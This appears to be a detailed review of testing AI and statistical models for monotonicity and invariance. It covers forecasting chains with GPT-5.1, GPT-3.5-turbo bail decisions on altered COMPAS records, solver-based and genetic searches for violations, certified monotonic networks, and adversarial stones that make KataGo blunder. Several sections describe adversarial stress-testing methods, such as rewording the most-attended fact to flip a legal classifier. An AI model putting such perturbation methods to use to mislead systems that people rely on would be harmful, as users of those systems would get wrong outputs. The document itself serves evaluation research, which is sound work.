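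Yuan and colleagues tested a stronger forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, on ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The search tool returned only sources published before each question's release. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write questions related to 243 prediction-market questions and 1,344 questions based on public datasets. Some of the new questions formed chains in which each event implies the next. GPT-5.1 forecast every question independently.

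They measured monotonicity by the average size of the wrong-way steps. In a chain of $k$ events with forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_k$ that should never fall, the violation is

$$\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{r=1}^{k-1} \max(0,\; p_r - p_{r+1}).$$

Steps in the right direction count as zero. Unlike the rank correlation, this measure distinguishes a reversal of 1 percentage point from a reversal of 30. GPT-5.1's average was 0.0186, or just under 2 percentage points per step.

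We cannot convert that average into a violation rate without knowing how large the reversals were. About 19% of the steps went the wrong way if the reversals averaged 10 points, and nearly half did if they averaged 4 points. The result still shows that web search and a much newer model did not remove the problem.

Badly written questions probably caused few of these violations. A language model checked the 1,587 chains and approved 1,562. The researchers then read 50 of the approved chains and found no mistakes, which makes it unlikely that more than about 6% were faulty.

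The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise the forecasts. It reads all the questions in a group, along with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, and gives each question a new probability. This cut the average wrong-way step from 0.0186 to 0.0032. The researchers could have removed every violation by moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values, as with the two football forecasts that became 0.45. They preferred to use the reasoning because the numbers alone do not show which forecast is more likely to be wrong.

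## Bail: the same defendant with a longer or shorter record

The rule that a worse criminal record should not make release more likely depends on beliefs about risk, law and fairness, all of which people can dispute, whereas the forecasting rule that an event is at least as likely to happen by a later deadline follows from logic.

### What a bail decision weighs

Bail is release before trial on the condition that the accused returns to court, sometimes with money as security. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, describe it as a balance between the presumption of innocence, personal liberty, public safety and the duty to appear. They report that more than two-thirds of the people in American jails are awaiting trial, and that about a third of people detained before trial are there because they could not pay bail.

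A judge can usually do more than grant or deny bail. In the application that *Triage Score* (2026) analyses, the judge can release a defendant without payment, set low cash bail, set high cash bail or order detention. These options run from mild to severe for any one defendant, so a monotonicity check could use all four. It would then catch a model that recommended lower cash bail when the same defendant had a longer record. A check based only on whether bail was granted would miss this error, because both recommendations grant bail.

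### The COMPAS data and the altered copies

American courts have used COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, in bail decisions. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, collected the records of people the tool had scored in Broward County, Florida, to find out whether the scores were racially biased. The data include each person's demographic details, the reason for the arrest, the number and type of earlier offences, and whether the person reoffended within two years. They do not include a correct bail decision for anyone.

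The size of the dataset depends on how researchers clean it. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version with 11,001 people and 52 attributes per person, many of them irrelevant to prediction, such as names and arrest dates. Keeping only eight attributes left 2,539 distinct entries, so a model given only those eight cannot distinguish between many of the defendants.

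Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 defendants from the ProPublica data and made ten counterfactual records for each, five milder and five harsher. For each record, they randomly picked one or two of four entries (the current charge and the numbers of prior crimes, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours) and made them slightly more or less serious. They left age and sex unchanged.

| | Original | Harsher copy | Milder copy |
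|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 29, male | 29, male | 29, male |
| Charge | Grand theft (felony) | Grand theft (felony) | Petty theft (misdemeanour) |
| Prior crimes | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Both changes in the harsher copy point the same way, so the two records have a clear order.

Changing the charge between felony and misdemeanour is a less reliable test than changing the counts. The distinction depends on the maximum punishment, which is only a rough guide to the risk of releasing someone. In Florida, possession of cocaine is a felony and simple battery is a misdemeanour. A judge who worries about violence could reasonably release the person charged with possession and detain the one charged with battery, although the check would rank the battery case as milder. Swapping murder for petty theft, an example from Fluri and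 colleagues, does not raise this doubt. A tester could avoid the problem by changing only the degree of the same kind of offence, as in the table.

The researchers put each record into a short paragraph and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether the person should be released on bail. The paragraph gave the defendant's sex and age but not race. They instructed the model to act as an expert assistant to a judge, reason only from the information provided, and weigh several factors before ending with yes or no.

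### What GPT-3.5-turbo did

Sometimes the model did not follow the last instruction and was undecided or left the decision to the judge. Fluri and colleagues ranked these answers between no and yes. They counted the model as inconsistent on a defendant if its answer for any of the ten copies changed in the wrong direction.

| Randomness setting | Defendants with a violation | Share of 1,560 | Yes changed to no | No changed to yes |
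|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 5.0% | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 1.35% | 1 | 1 |

A change from yes to no counts as a violation only if the copy has a milder record than the original, so the model apparently refused bail to seven defendants after their records improved. It granted bail to three others after their records got worse. The remaining 68 violations at a setting of 0 involved an undecided answer.

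Whether those 68 are errors depends on what "undecided" means. The ranking makes sense if the model leans less strongly against release when it is undecided than when it answers no. But a model may also become undecided because a file raises more questions. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) prints a reply in which GPT-4o would not predict whether a defendant with a drug charge and two prior convictions would reoffend, and mentioned missing context such as the nature of the earlier crimes. A longer record leaves more of this context missing, so a move from no to undecided need not be a move towards leniency. The ten outright reversals, 0.6% of defendants, are firmer evidence of error.

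The 5% is a share of defendants, and the share of comparisons that failed could be much lower. If each of the 78 defendants had only one copy that broke the rule, violations would make up 0.5% of the 15,600 comparisons. When the model refuses bail on the original record, no answer on a milder copy can break the rule, and when it grants bail, no answer on a harsher copy can. Only half the comparisons, five per defendant, could therefore expose a yes or no as inconsistent, and the rate among those would be about 1%.

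Noise that caused a wrong-way change in 1% of these comparisons would explain nearly the whole result, and Fluri and colleagues did not repeat identical bail files to measure it. But more randomness should have produced more violations, and the count fell from 78 to 21 at the higher setting of 0.5. They do not explain the drop. The model may have been undecided less often at that setting, which would remove most of the opportunities for small wrong-way moves.

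Fluri and colleagues also asked the model to predict reoffending from the same kind of records and saw similar inconsistencies. They consider even the low rate of outright reversals unacceptable in real use, because a defendant could benefit from having committed more crimes. This is a judgment about what courts should tolerate, and it applies even at one reversal in 156 defendants. The language model tested dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show how often a current one would fail.

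A low violation rate can also mean that the model rarely reacts to the record. The published counts omit how often a milder record changed the decision from no to yes. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this lack of response and applied it to predictions of reoffending. They define responsiveness as the probability that a feasible change to someone's data produces a chosen result, such as a low-risk prediction. If that probability is close to zero, the person can do almost nothing to get that result.

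Proving that a model is unresponsive takes many copies. To claim with a 5% risk of error that fewer than a share $\tau$ of the possible changes would help, the tester needs at least

$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\tau)}$$

altered records, none of which gets the better result. For $\tau = 0.01$ that is 299 records per defendant. Five milder copies that all fail to win bail would only rule out a share above about 45%. The 2023 test therefore had enough copies to catch some reversals but far too few to identify a defendant whose record made no difference.

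### Simpler classifiers on the same data

Fluri and colleagues attribute the low violation rate to the small number of entries in each file, which makes it easy for a model to follow simple rules. An earlier experiment casts some doubt on this. Christakis and colleagues trained two small classifiers on the COMPAS data, a neural network with three hidden layers and a decision tree, and tested both with their language Nomos. These classifiers also had few entries per file, but the network broke one rule in at least 12% of the tests.

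The researchers wrote 12 rules, two for each of six entries in the record. One rule in each pair required that the predicted risk not fall when the entry got worse, and the other that it not rise when the entry improved. They ran 5,000 tests per rule, repeated the procedure with ten random seeds, and counted each distinct violation once. The table gives the average count for the eight rules that at least one classifier violated.

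| Change to the record | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| More felonies | 42.9 | 3.5 |
| More misdemeanours | 619.7 | 0 |
| Fewer misdemeanours | 4.0 | 0 |
| More prior offences | 0.5 | 90.0 |
| Fewer prior offences | 0 | 97.2 |
| More offences of other kinds | 289.0 | 91.1 |
| Fewer offences of other kinds | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Newly marked as a violent reoffender | 0.9 | 5.0 |

The classifiers learned from the same data, but the network handled prior offences almost perfectly and misdemeanours badly, while the tree did the reverse. An audit that changed only the number of priors would have found almost no faults in the network.

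Adding misdemeanours caused about 150 times as many violations in the network as removing them. A likely reason is that adding them can create a record unlike any in the training data, so the network has to extrapolate, while removing them brings the record closer to the short ones that are common in that data. Some of the rules that neither classifier broke were easy to satisfy. For example, whether the person was marked as a reoffender almost never affected the predictions, so changing that mark was unlikely to push them the wrong way.

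These figures are not a fair comparison with GPT-3.5-turbo. Across all 12 rules, the network failed about 1.6% of its tests and the tree about 0.5%, but these are rates per comparison, and a single test could add up to ten felonies. Fluri and colleagues made small changes and reported a rate per defendant. Still, having few inputs evidently does not make a model consistent. GPT-3.5-turbo may instead have done well because it was trained on a great deal of text in which longer records count against people, whereas the small classifiers were trained only on the table.

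Christakis and colleagues tested rules about reoffending, not bail, so the rules are not strictly sound. Some of the 620 violations could therefore be exceptions to the rules, but bad extrapolation is the more likely cause because the network did much better on felonies and priors.

### Newer tests on criminal cases

Recent tests of language models on criminal cases have mostly varied details other than the length of the record. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on invented decisions in ten areas, one of them criminal justice. They ran invariance checks, changing details that should not matter, such as a name, the prestige of an expert's employer or the wording of a statistic.

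The verdict rarely changed in the criminal cases, with the highest of the three rates being 2.8%, for changes of credentials. To measure noise, Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or a single synonym in cases from all ten areas, and about 5% of the decisions changed. The criminal cases therefore show no detectable bias of the kinds they tested. Basu and Chakraborty also wrote 300 cases from the charges, prior records and ages in the COMPAS data and gave them to GPT-5.2. The verdict changed more often on these than on the invented cases, but they compared GPT-5.2 alone with the combined results of eleven models, so either the model or the cases could explain the difference.

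The noise figure is useful to anyone repeating the bail test. If half of the changes it measures went the wrong way, the test would flag about 12% of defendants from noise alone, with five comparisons each. That is more than twice the share that GPT-3.5-turbo got wrong.

*Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment on sexual assault with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, varying the number of allegations and the defendant's race and social status. Changing the number of allegations comes closer to varying severity. But the experiment compares average verdicts between versions of a case, and an average can rise with the number of allegations even if some individual verdicts fall.

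The same limitation applies to *From Arraignment to Resolution*, in which Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a model on 2,533 cases from an American city to predict the outcome of the next hearing, such as a bond, a release or a guilty plea. When they altered the inputs, the predictions changed most in response to the number of prior cases and less in response to race. This test measures how strongly the model uses the record, but a monotonicity check would have to look for individual defendants whose predictions moved the wrong way.

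A violation would also mean something different in their model, because its ground truth is what the court did. If a court sometimes treats people with longer records more leniently, a model that predicts this correctly will break the rule. The violation would then be evidence about the court, and removing it would make the model less accurate. This reasoning does not justify violations in a model that advises judges.

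Severity is harder to change in a written case file than in a table of numbers. *PROSE* (2026) studies a bias towards guilty verdicts in Chinese criminal cases by adding a fact that should clear the defendant. Its review instructions require the new fact to satisfy a particular legal doctrine and cover every act that would be enough to establish the charge. If the defendant stole twice and the new fact excuses only one theft, a guilty verdict is still correct. The fact must also be true before or during the act, since a later event cannot excuse a completed offence, and the other material facts must stay the same. Adding one to the number of prior crimes leaves less room for such mistakes, which is a good reason to begin with records like those in the COMPAS data.

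### When a longer record could be a good sign

An extra offence on a record is also evidence that the person has been through the courts before. Suppose one defendant has never been charged before, and another has three convictions but attended every hearing. A judge who cares only about whether they will return to court has direct evidence that the second is reliable and none for the first. Releasing the second and detaining the first would break the monotonicity rule, but the second could be more likely to return.

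The files given to GPT-3.5-turbo listed the number of convictions but nothing about court attendance, and the prompt told the model to use only the information provided. Anyone defending a reversal on grounds of attendance would have to assume that each additional conviction implies good attendance, although it could just as well follow a missed hearing and an arrest. A tester can remove this doubt by adding the number of missed hearings to every file and keeping it fixed while the number of offences changes.

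The federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 also lists criminal history and record of appearing in court as separate factors for a judge to consider. States differ on the purpose of the bail decision. New York has traditionally based it on whether the defendant will return to court, while federal judges also consider danger to the public. An additional conviction in a case where the defendant attended every hearing is therefore a stronger argument for release under New York's approach than in federal court, where a judge might also treat the conviction as evidence of danger.

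The check still applies when the law requires judges to ignore part of a record. If a judge must disregard juvenile offences, two files that differ only in those offences should get the same decision, which satisfies the rule. The rule would fail only where the law counted an additional offence in the defendant's favour.

Real data can make defendants with longer records look safer than they are, because it doesn't show what detained defendants would have done if released. Steging and Zbiegień studied 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. When a judge denied bail, the defendant failed to appear in only 0.01% of cases, because people in jail have little opportunity to miss court. An invented example shows what a model might learn from such data.

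| | Shorter record | Longer record |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court if released | 10% | 20% |
| Detained before trial | 20% | 80% |
| Miss court in the data | 8% | 4% |

The longer record doubles the true risk, but the recorded rate falls by half because the judge detained most of the defendants with longer records. A model that fits the data perfectly would therefore predict a lower risk for the longer record. The monotonicity check would catch this error, but a test against the recorded outcomes would miss it because the model's predictions match those outcomes.

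Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling the hidden outcomes. One keeps the recorded outcomes, so it runs the risk shown in the table. Another assumes that every detained defendant would have missed court. In the example, this would give rates of 28% for the shorter record and 84% for the longer one, which are in the right order but far too high. A third trains only on released defendants, who may differ from the rest in ways the data do not record. All five methods depend on assumptions that nobody can verify, and the choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model did.

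### Whether a bail decision has a correct answer

Someone who knew every defendant's exact risk would still have to decide how much risk justifies detention. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) work through an example with three options: release, supervised release, and detention. They keep the facts fixed and vary the weights on two harms, the harm to the public from a crime that detention would have prevented and the harm to a defendant detained unnecessarily. The recommended decision changes with the weights, and data about defendants cannot determine which weights are right.

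The monotonicity rule doesn't require an answer to that question. Let $r(x)$ be the risk of releasing a defendant with record $x$, $H$ the harm if things go wrong, and $D$ the cost of detention, including the loss of liberty. A judge who weighs these against each other releases the defendant when

$$r(x)\,H < D.$$

Suppose $x'$ is a worse record and its risk is at least as high. If the judge releases the defendant with $x'$, then

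$$r(x)\,H \le r(x')\,H < D,$$

so the judge should release the one with $x$ too. This holds for a strict judge and a lenient one, whatever values they give to $H$ and $D$. A reversal means that the decisions do not follow from any single pair of weights, or that the model rates the worse record as less risky. The check can therefore expose an error even if reasonable people would never agree on which of the two defendants to release.

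The argument assumes that risk does not fall as the record gets worse. Fluri and colleagues do not rely only on that assumption, because they also say it is unfair for a defendant with a worse record to get a better outcome. Their fairness argument treats the rule as a norm about how courts should treat people. A detained defendant could fairly complain that he would be free if he had committed another burglary, and a method of deciding bail that produces such cases rewards crime, if only slightly.

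The two justifications agree in most cases but give different answers when the longer record includes evidence in the defendant's favour, such as perfect attendance at three earlier trials. Someone who regards bail purely as risk management would accept the reversal in such a case, while someone who holds the fairness norm strictly would reject it and could satisfy the norm by releasing both defendants. Neither position is obviously wrong, but the disagreement matters little for the 2023 test because its files contained no attendance records. For those files, changing the number of offences is close to a sound check. The changes of charge and the undecided answers are the test's weaker points.

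Decisions can be consistent and still be bad. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported on a pretrial risk tool that uses age and nine factors related to criminal history. The professors who studied it found that it predicted misbehaviour too often and so recommended overly harsh measures. A monotonicity check would not detect this fault if the tool were about equally harsh on everyone.

### How consistent human judges are

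No one can run the same check on ordinary court decisions, because a judge never sees the same defendant with two different criminal histories. Researchers have to compare different defendants or different judges.

Inquest describes an analysis of nearly 70,000 arraignments in New York City. Judges who had worked as prosecutors or police officers were about 4% more likely to order detention than judges with no background in either law enforcement or legal services, and the cash bail they set was roughly 32% higher. The researchers controlled for the charge, the criminal history and other factors, so a defendant's chances seem to depend partly on who hears the case. This is closer to a failed invariance check than to a failed monotonicity check. Each judge could still be consistent, because a strict judge and a lenient one can each apply a steady standard.

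Testing a single judge is harder because nobody knows what the judge is trying to achieve. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) addresses this by separating mistakes about risk from preferences. A judge who detains many low-risk defendants may simply value caution, but misjudging how likely particular groups are to miss court is a mistake whatever the judge's preferences.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan looked for such mistakes in 758,027 detention decisions from New York City. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that at least 32% of the judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Roughly, this means that accurate predictions and a steady weighting of the costs could not explain those judges' decisions. The reasoning resembles the inequality above, where one pair of weights and a correct ranking of risk cannot produce a reversal.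 Comparing the 32% with the 5% for GPT-3.5-turbo cannot show whether the model or the judges were more consistent, because the 32% is the share of judges with some inconsistency among a large number of decisions, while the 5% is a share of defendants.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Professional judges in the same experiment had shown the opposite pattern. A model that follows formal rules this closely might do well on a check that varies only the length of a record, while human judges might do worse because they respond to the defendant as a person. But sympathy would not justify treating a defendant more leniently with the longer record, since the files are otherwise identical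 and the defendant is equally sympathetic in both.

A similar experiment could measure monotonicity in both judges and models. Judges who saw both versions of a file would notice the change and correct for it, so each judge would have to see only one version, or see the second much later among many other cases. If different judges read the two versions, some would be stricter than others, which would add noise, and the experiment would need many judges per file to detect a reversal rate as low as the model's 0.6%.

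## Searching for violations instead of sampling them

When Fluri and colleagues mirrored 400,000 positions from master-level games, Leela's two evaluations never differed by more than 0.75. A violation that occurs on a fraction $p$ of positions has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of escaping a random sample of $n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

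which is 7.5 per million when $n$ is 400,000. A tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. An engine that evaluated a million positions a day could still make seven such errors daily.

Lowering the bound to 1 per million would take 3 million positions, and finding a violation that occurs once in a million positions would take a million tries on average. Fluri and colleagues' Leela experiments already used 73.5 days of GPU time.

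The bound also covers only middle-game positions from strong players' games, not endings, composed problems or positions chosen because the engine misjudges them. Adversarial search looks for misjudged inputs by choosing tests that make violations larger or more frequent.

### A genetic algorithm for chess positions

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate inputs and breeds new ones from those that score best. It needs only black-box access, since the score depends on the system's outputs alone. Fluri and colleagues used one to look for boards that Leela evaluates differently after a 180-degree rotation.

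The program started with 1,000 random boards without pawns or castling rights, on which both players had the same four pieces. A board's fitness was the difference between Leela's evaluations of the board and of its rotated copy. The program then chose parents by tournament selection, taking the board with the largest difference from each randomly drawn group.

The program then used crossover to exchange pieces between two parents. If both players had a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, it could swap the two knights for the two bishops. Finally, it mutated every board with a randomly chosen rule. It might move a piece to an empty square, play a legal move without a capture, change whose turn it was, flip or rotate the board, or replace one type of piece with another for both players. These rules kept the two sides' pieces equal, so the search used the same kind of position as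 the random test.

The program repeated this for 20 generations, or fewer if it met a stopping condition, and then started again with a new random population. It continued until it had analysed 50,000 boards, the same number as the random search. Leela used 1,600 nodes per evaluation, four times as many as in the main experiments.

| Search | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
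|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Genetic, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Genetic, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

Random search found about 25 boards with a difference above 0.5, while the genetic algorithm found between about 100 and 250. Only the genetic algorithm found a difference above 1, which is more than the distance between a draw and a win.

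Small differences became rarer, however. Fluri and colleagues do not explain why, but part of the reason may be how they measured the differences. Their standard check on random boards applies seven rotations and reflections and records the largest difference, while the genetic algorithm used only one rotation. If the random search in this comparison followed the standard check, each random board had seven chances to exceed 0.05, while each board produced by the genetic algorithm had one. The comparison would then understate the genetic algorithm's advantage in finding large differences. The algorithm would also have needed only two evaluations per board, compared with eight for the random search.

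The fitness score probably matters too. A board with a difference of 0.06 is unlikely to be chosen as a parent over one with a difference of 0.6. The population may therefore drift towards positions that depend on a single tactic, such as an attack that either wins or fails. In these positions, a small change to the board tends to produce either a huge difference or almost none. Among boards with a difference above 0.05, about 1 in 300 random boards exceeded 0.5, compared with between 1 in 18 and 1 in 45 in the genetic runs.

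The number of violations can exceed the number of separate faults. A child that differs from its parent by one quiet move may expose the same misjudgement. Rotating a board by 180 degrees swaps the two boards being compared, so a violation and its rotated copy are the same finding. The budget of 50,000 boards covers only about two and a half full runs of 20 generations, so each result depends on a few starting populations. This may be why the share of boards above 0.5 varied from 0.2% to 0.5%.

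### Why the search rate is not a failure rate

The 0.5% in the second run is a share of the boards that the algorithm chose to examine, so it cannot be used to predict how often Leela will fail in a game. More generations before each restart might have raised the share without any change to Leela.

In principle, a tester can correct for a biased choice of inputs. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that input $x$ comes up in ordinary use, $q(x)$ the chance that the test selects it, and $v(x)$ equal 1 if it causes a violation and 0 if not. The failure rate in use is then

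$$r = \sum_x p(x)\,v(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,v(x),$$

provided that the test can select every input that occurs in use. The tester gives each violation the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, so a violation that the test was a thousand times more likely to select counts for a thousandth as much. With a genetic algorithm, nobody knows $q(x)$, because the chance of reaching a board depends on all the boards before it.

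Even the random rate of 0.05% does not describe normal chess, since games rarely reach a board with eight pieces and no pawns. Sampling the positions that users analyse would better measure how often an engine misleads them. The search better shows how wrong the engine can be, and what might happen if an opponent chose the positions.

### Rewording the fact that matters most

A tester with access to a system's internals may need to search very little. Fluri and colleagues tested a classifier that reads the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and predicts whether the state breached the European Convention on Human Rights. They built it on a version of BERT, an early language model, trained on legal texts. They used 500 cases, each a list of facts in ordinary prose.

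In the black-box version of the test, they picked one fact at random, had GPT-3.5-turbo reword it, and compared the classifier's predictions before and after. In the white-box version, they reworded the fact that got the most weight in the classifier's final attention layer, which combines the facts. They checked by hand that the rewordings kept the original meaning.

In the black-box test, random rewordings changed the prediction only when it was already close to 50%. Rewording the most heavily weighted fact reversed half of the "no breach" predictions and 7% of the "breach" predictions. Judged by the black-box test alone, the classifier would have seemed safe to use on all but borderline cases.

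Fluri and colleagues read the imbalance as a strong bias towards finding a breach. Alternatively, GPT-3.5-turbo's style, which differs from a court's, may push the classifier in that direction. Style alone does not explain the results, because random rewordings in the same style changed few predictions, but it might still matter when it affects the fact on which the prediction depends. As a further control, a lawyer could reword the same facts in the court's own style.

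The only choice in this search was which fact to reword, and each case needed just one new prediction. A tester without access to the attention layer could try something similar by deleting each fact in turn and rewording the one whose removal changed the prediction most. For a case with 30 facts, that would take about 30 extra predictions.

### Searching for monotonicity violations through a copy of the model

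The chess search and the human-rights test both looked for failures of invariance. For monotonicity, random testing can be enough if violations are common. Christakis and colleagues ran 5,000 tests per rule on randomly drawn inputs and found violations of 24 of their 30 rules. The rules covered criminal records, loans, images, speech, hotel reviews and a simulated moon landing.

Only the moon landing involved something closer to a search. The researchers ran a fuzzer for two hours and took the starting states from its output. A fuzzer is a program that generates many varied inputs to try to cause failures. They left coverage-guided testing, which favours inputs that exercise parts of a program earlier tests missed, to future work.

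Their method has trouble with rare violations. When they added prior offences to COMPAS records, their neural network broke the rule only 0.5 times per 5,000 tests on average. At that rate, they would find no violation in about 60% of runs.

Sharma and Wehrheim search more directly, with a method they call verification-based testing. They treat the model under test as a black box, build a decision tree that imitates it, and then look for violations in the tree.

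1. Run the model on randomly chosen records and store its answers.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those answers.
3. Translate the tree into a logical formula about two records. Add the condition that the second record ranks at least as high as the first but gets a lower answer.
4. Give the formula to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions or proves that no such values exist. If none exist, stop without a result.
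5. Have the solver find more pairs, either by forbidding values it has already used or by reversing a condition on the path that one of the records takes through the tree.
6. Run the original model on all these pairs. If any pair breaks the rule, report it and stop.
7. Otherwise, add the records on which the tree and the model disagreed to the training data and return to step 2. Give up after about 1,000 pairs.

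Step 6 prevents false alarms, because the method reports a violation only if the original model commits it.

Their toy loan model shows what the solver does. The tree predicts as follows.

| Contract length | Income | Predicted loan |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | Under $30,000 | None |
| Under 10 | $30,000 or more | High |
| 10 or more | Under $50,000 | Medium |
| 10 or more | $50,000 or more | High |

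The solver found the violation described earlier, in which an applicant with an income of $30,000 gets a smaller loan at a contract length of 10 than at 9. When the researchers ruled out 9, it returned 8, and then 7.

Random testing would also find this fault quickly. Suppose a tester draws incomes evenly from $0 to $100,000 and the first contract length from 1 to 20, then draws the second length from those at least as long as the first. About 1 pair in 16 would break the rule, because the fault affects incomes from $30,000 up to $50,000. If it affected only incomes between $30,000 and $30,100, about 1 pair in 3,000 would break the rule. The solver would find either fault with about the same effort, since it works with the boundaries in the tree instead of relying on chance to hit the range.

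Sharma and Wehrheim trained 90 models, using nine learning methods on each of ten datasets, and compared three ways of testing them. Verification-based testing found violations in 68 models and was the fastest of the three on every model. Adaptive random testing, which draws pairs at random but gives priority to those unlike the ones already tested, found violations in 58. Hypothesis, a standard tool that generates random test cases, found them in 42.

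Ten of the models came from LightGBM, a learning program that can enforce monotonicity during training. Two of these still had violations, which only verification-based testing found. A monotonicity guarantee from the training software is therefore worth testing, and random tests may miss violations.

The method found no violations in nine models where one of the other two methods did. All nine came from two datasets on which the models were inaccurate, and the researchers suspect that the trees generalised differently from the models. At least 77 of the 90 models broke the rule, so this method, the best of the three, missed at least 12% of the faulty ones. For 7 of the 90, the search ended at once because the first tree already obeyed the rule, although the model itself might still have broken it.

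The solver also needs inputs that are numbers or can be converted to numbers. To test a language model that makes bail decisions, a tester could treat each defendant's entries as the inputs and the decision as the output, but the method could not search over the wording of a case.

### Proving that no violation exists

If a search finds no violation, a longer search might still find one. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) give a way to prove that a small network is monotonic on every input within a chosen range. Their method applies to networks of ReLU units, which output zero if their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. The output of such a network consists of straight pieces, and the network is monotonic in an input entry if no piece slopes the wrong way along that entry.

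With two layers, the network and its slope in entry $\ell$ are

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} a_i\, w_{i\ell},$$

where the second sum includes only the units whose input is positive. The task is to find the combination of active units with the lowest slope that some input can actually produce. If that slope is zero or more, no violation exists.

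A made-up risk score with two units shows why this can beat sampling. Let $x$ be the number of prior offences and

$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 3\max(0, x-5).$$

Up to five offences, only the first unit is active and the slope is 2. Beyond five, both are active and the slope is 2 − 3 = −1, so the score rises to 10 at five offences and falls to 9 at six. A tester whose records never had more than five offences would find no violations, but calculating the slopes reveals the negative one immediately.

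A layer with 100 units has up to $2^{100}$ combinations of active and inactive units, too many to list. Liu and colleagues instead express the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each unit is active. Standard solvers can rule out large groups of combinations at once. With 100 units in the first layer, verification took less than 4 seconds on a machine with 48 processor cores. An exact solution becomes impractical at around 1,000 such variables.

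The solver can also stop early and report a lower bound on the slope. If the bound is zero or more, the proof is complete. If it is negative, the tester doesn't know whether the network has a violation or the bound was too loose.

For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues split the network into pairs of layers and verify each pair separately. If every pair is monotonic, the whole network is too, but a monotonic network can contain pairs that are not, and it would then fail this check. They therefore train every pair to be monotonic by penalising slopes in the wrong direction. If the proof fails, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again.

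In an ordinary check of a network trained on COMPAS data, they also varied each of four entries in one defendant's criminal history while holding the others fixed, and the predicted risk always moved in the right direction. But the network gave a higher risk score to a record that was milder in several entries at once.

The two results are compatible. A tester can get from the original record to the milder one by lowering one entry at a time. The score is higher at the end than at the start, so at least one step must have raised it. That step starts from an intermediate record, in which other entries have already been lowered. Tests that alter one entry can find every fault of this kind if they start from enough different records, but they can miss some if they start only from the defendants in a file.

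No comparable proof is available for the language models in the forecasting and bail tests, because they have far more units than an exact solver can handle. Their input is also text, so the slope with respect to "one more conviction" is undefined.

### When a search finds flaws in the check

Guided search makes the weaknesses of a check more serious, because a search that rewards large violations will collect exceptions to the rule as readily as errors by the system. For example, the rule that a queen is at least as good as a rook almost never fails in random middle-game positions. But a genetic algorithm that rewarded large drops in evaluation after a queen replaced a rook could fill its population with positions where the queen allows stalemate and the engine is right to lower its evaluation.

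Fluri and colleagues did not face this problem, because the symmetries of an empty chessboard have no exceptions. In forecasting, a program that rewrote questions to maximise the disagreement between two forecasts would probably find pairs that differ subtly in meaning, such as one question about "deaths" and another about "casualties". A person would have to read the pairs with the largest disagreements, and false alarms could be much more common among them than in a random sample.

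Noise causes a similar problem. Suppose a language model moves the wrong way by chance in 1% of comparisons and has no systematic fault. A search that tries 1,000 pairs will find about ten apparent violations and may then concentrate on them. Rerunning each pair with fresh answers fixes this. Only about 1% would fail again by chance, so a pair that keeps failing probably reflects a real fault. Leela gave nearly identical results on repeated runs, so its violations did not need this step.

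### Adding meaningless stones in Go

Adversarial search has found blunders in Go programs that play far better than people. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for positions where adding one or two meaningless stones makes a strong program blunder. They counted a stone as meaningless if playing it was worth no more than passing. In one example, KataGo, a leading open-source program, was about to capture a large group of white stones. After the researchers added two meaningless stones, it saved four of its own stones instead and let the white group live.

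With 200 empty points on the board, there are 200 × 199 = 39,800 ways to add one black and one white stone, and the researchers have to confirm that each candidate pair changes nothing. Their method reduces the number of candidates and is usually more than 100 times faster than trying every one.

In 58% of the games they took from the program AlphaGo Zero, they found two stones that made KataGo play a losing move. KataGo was running 50 simulations per move, a small amount of search, and more simulations generally made the attack harder. When the neural networks they tested played without any search, the attack succeeded over 90% of the time. Amateur players who reviewed the examples agreed in 90% of cases that the program's move was obviously inferior. The 58% is the share of games in which their search found at least one such position. Like the figures for Leela, it doesn't measure how often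 the program fails in normal play.

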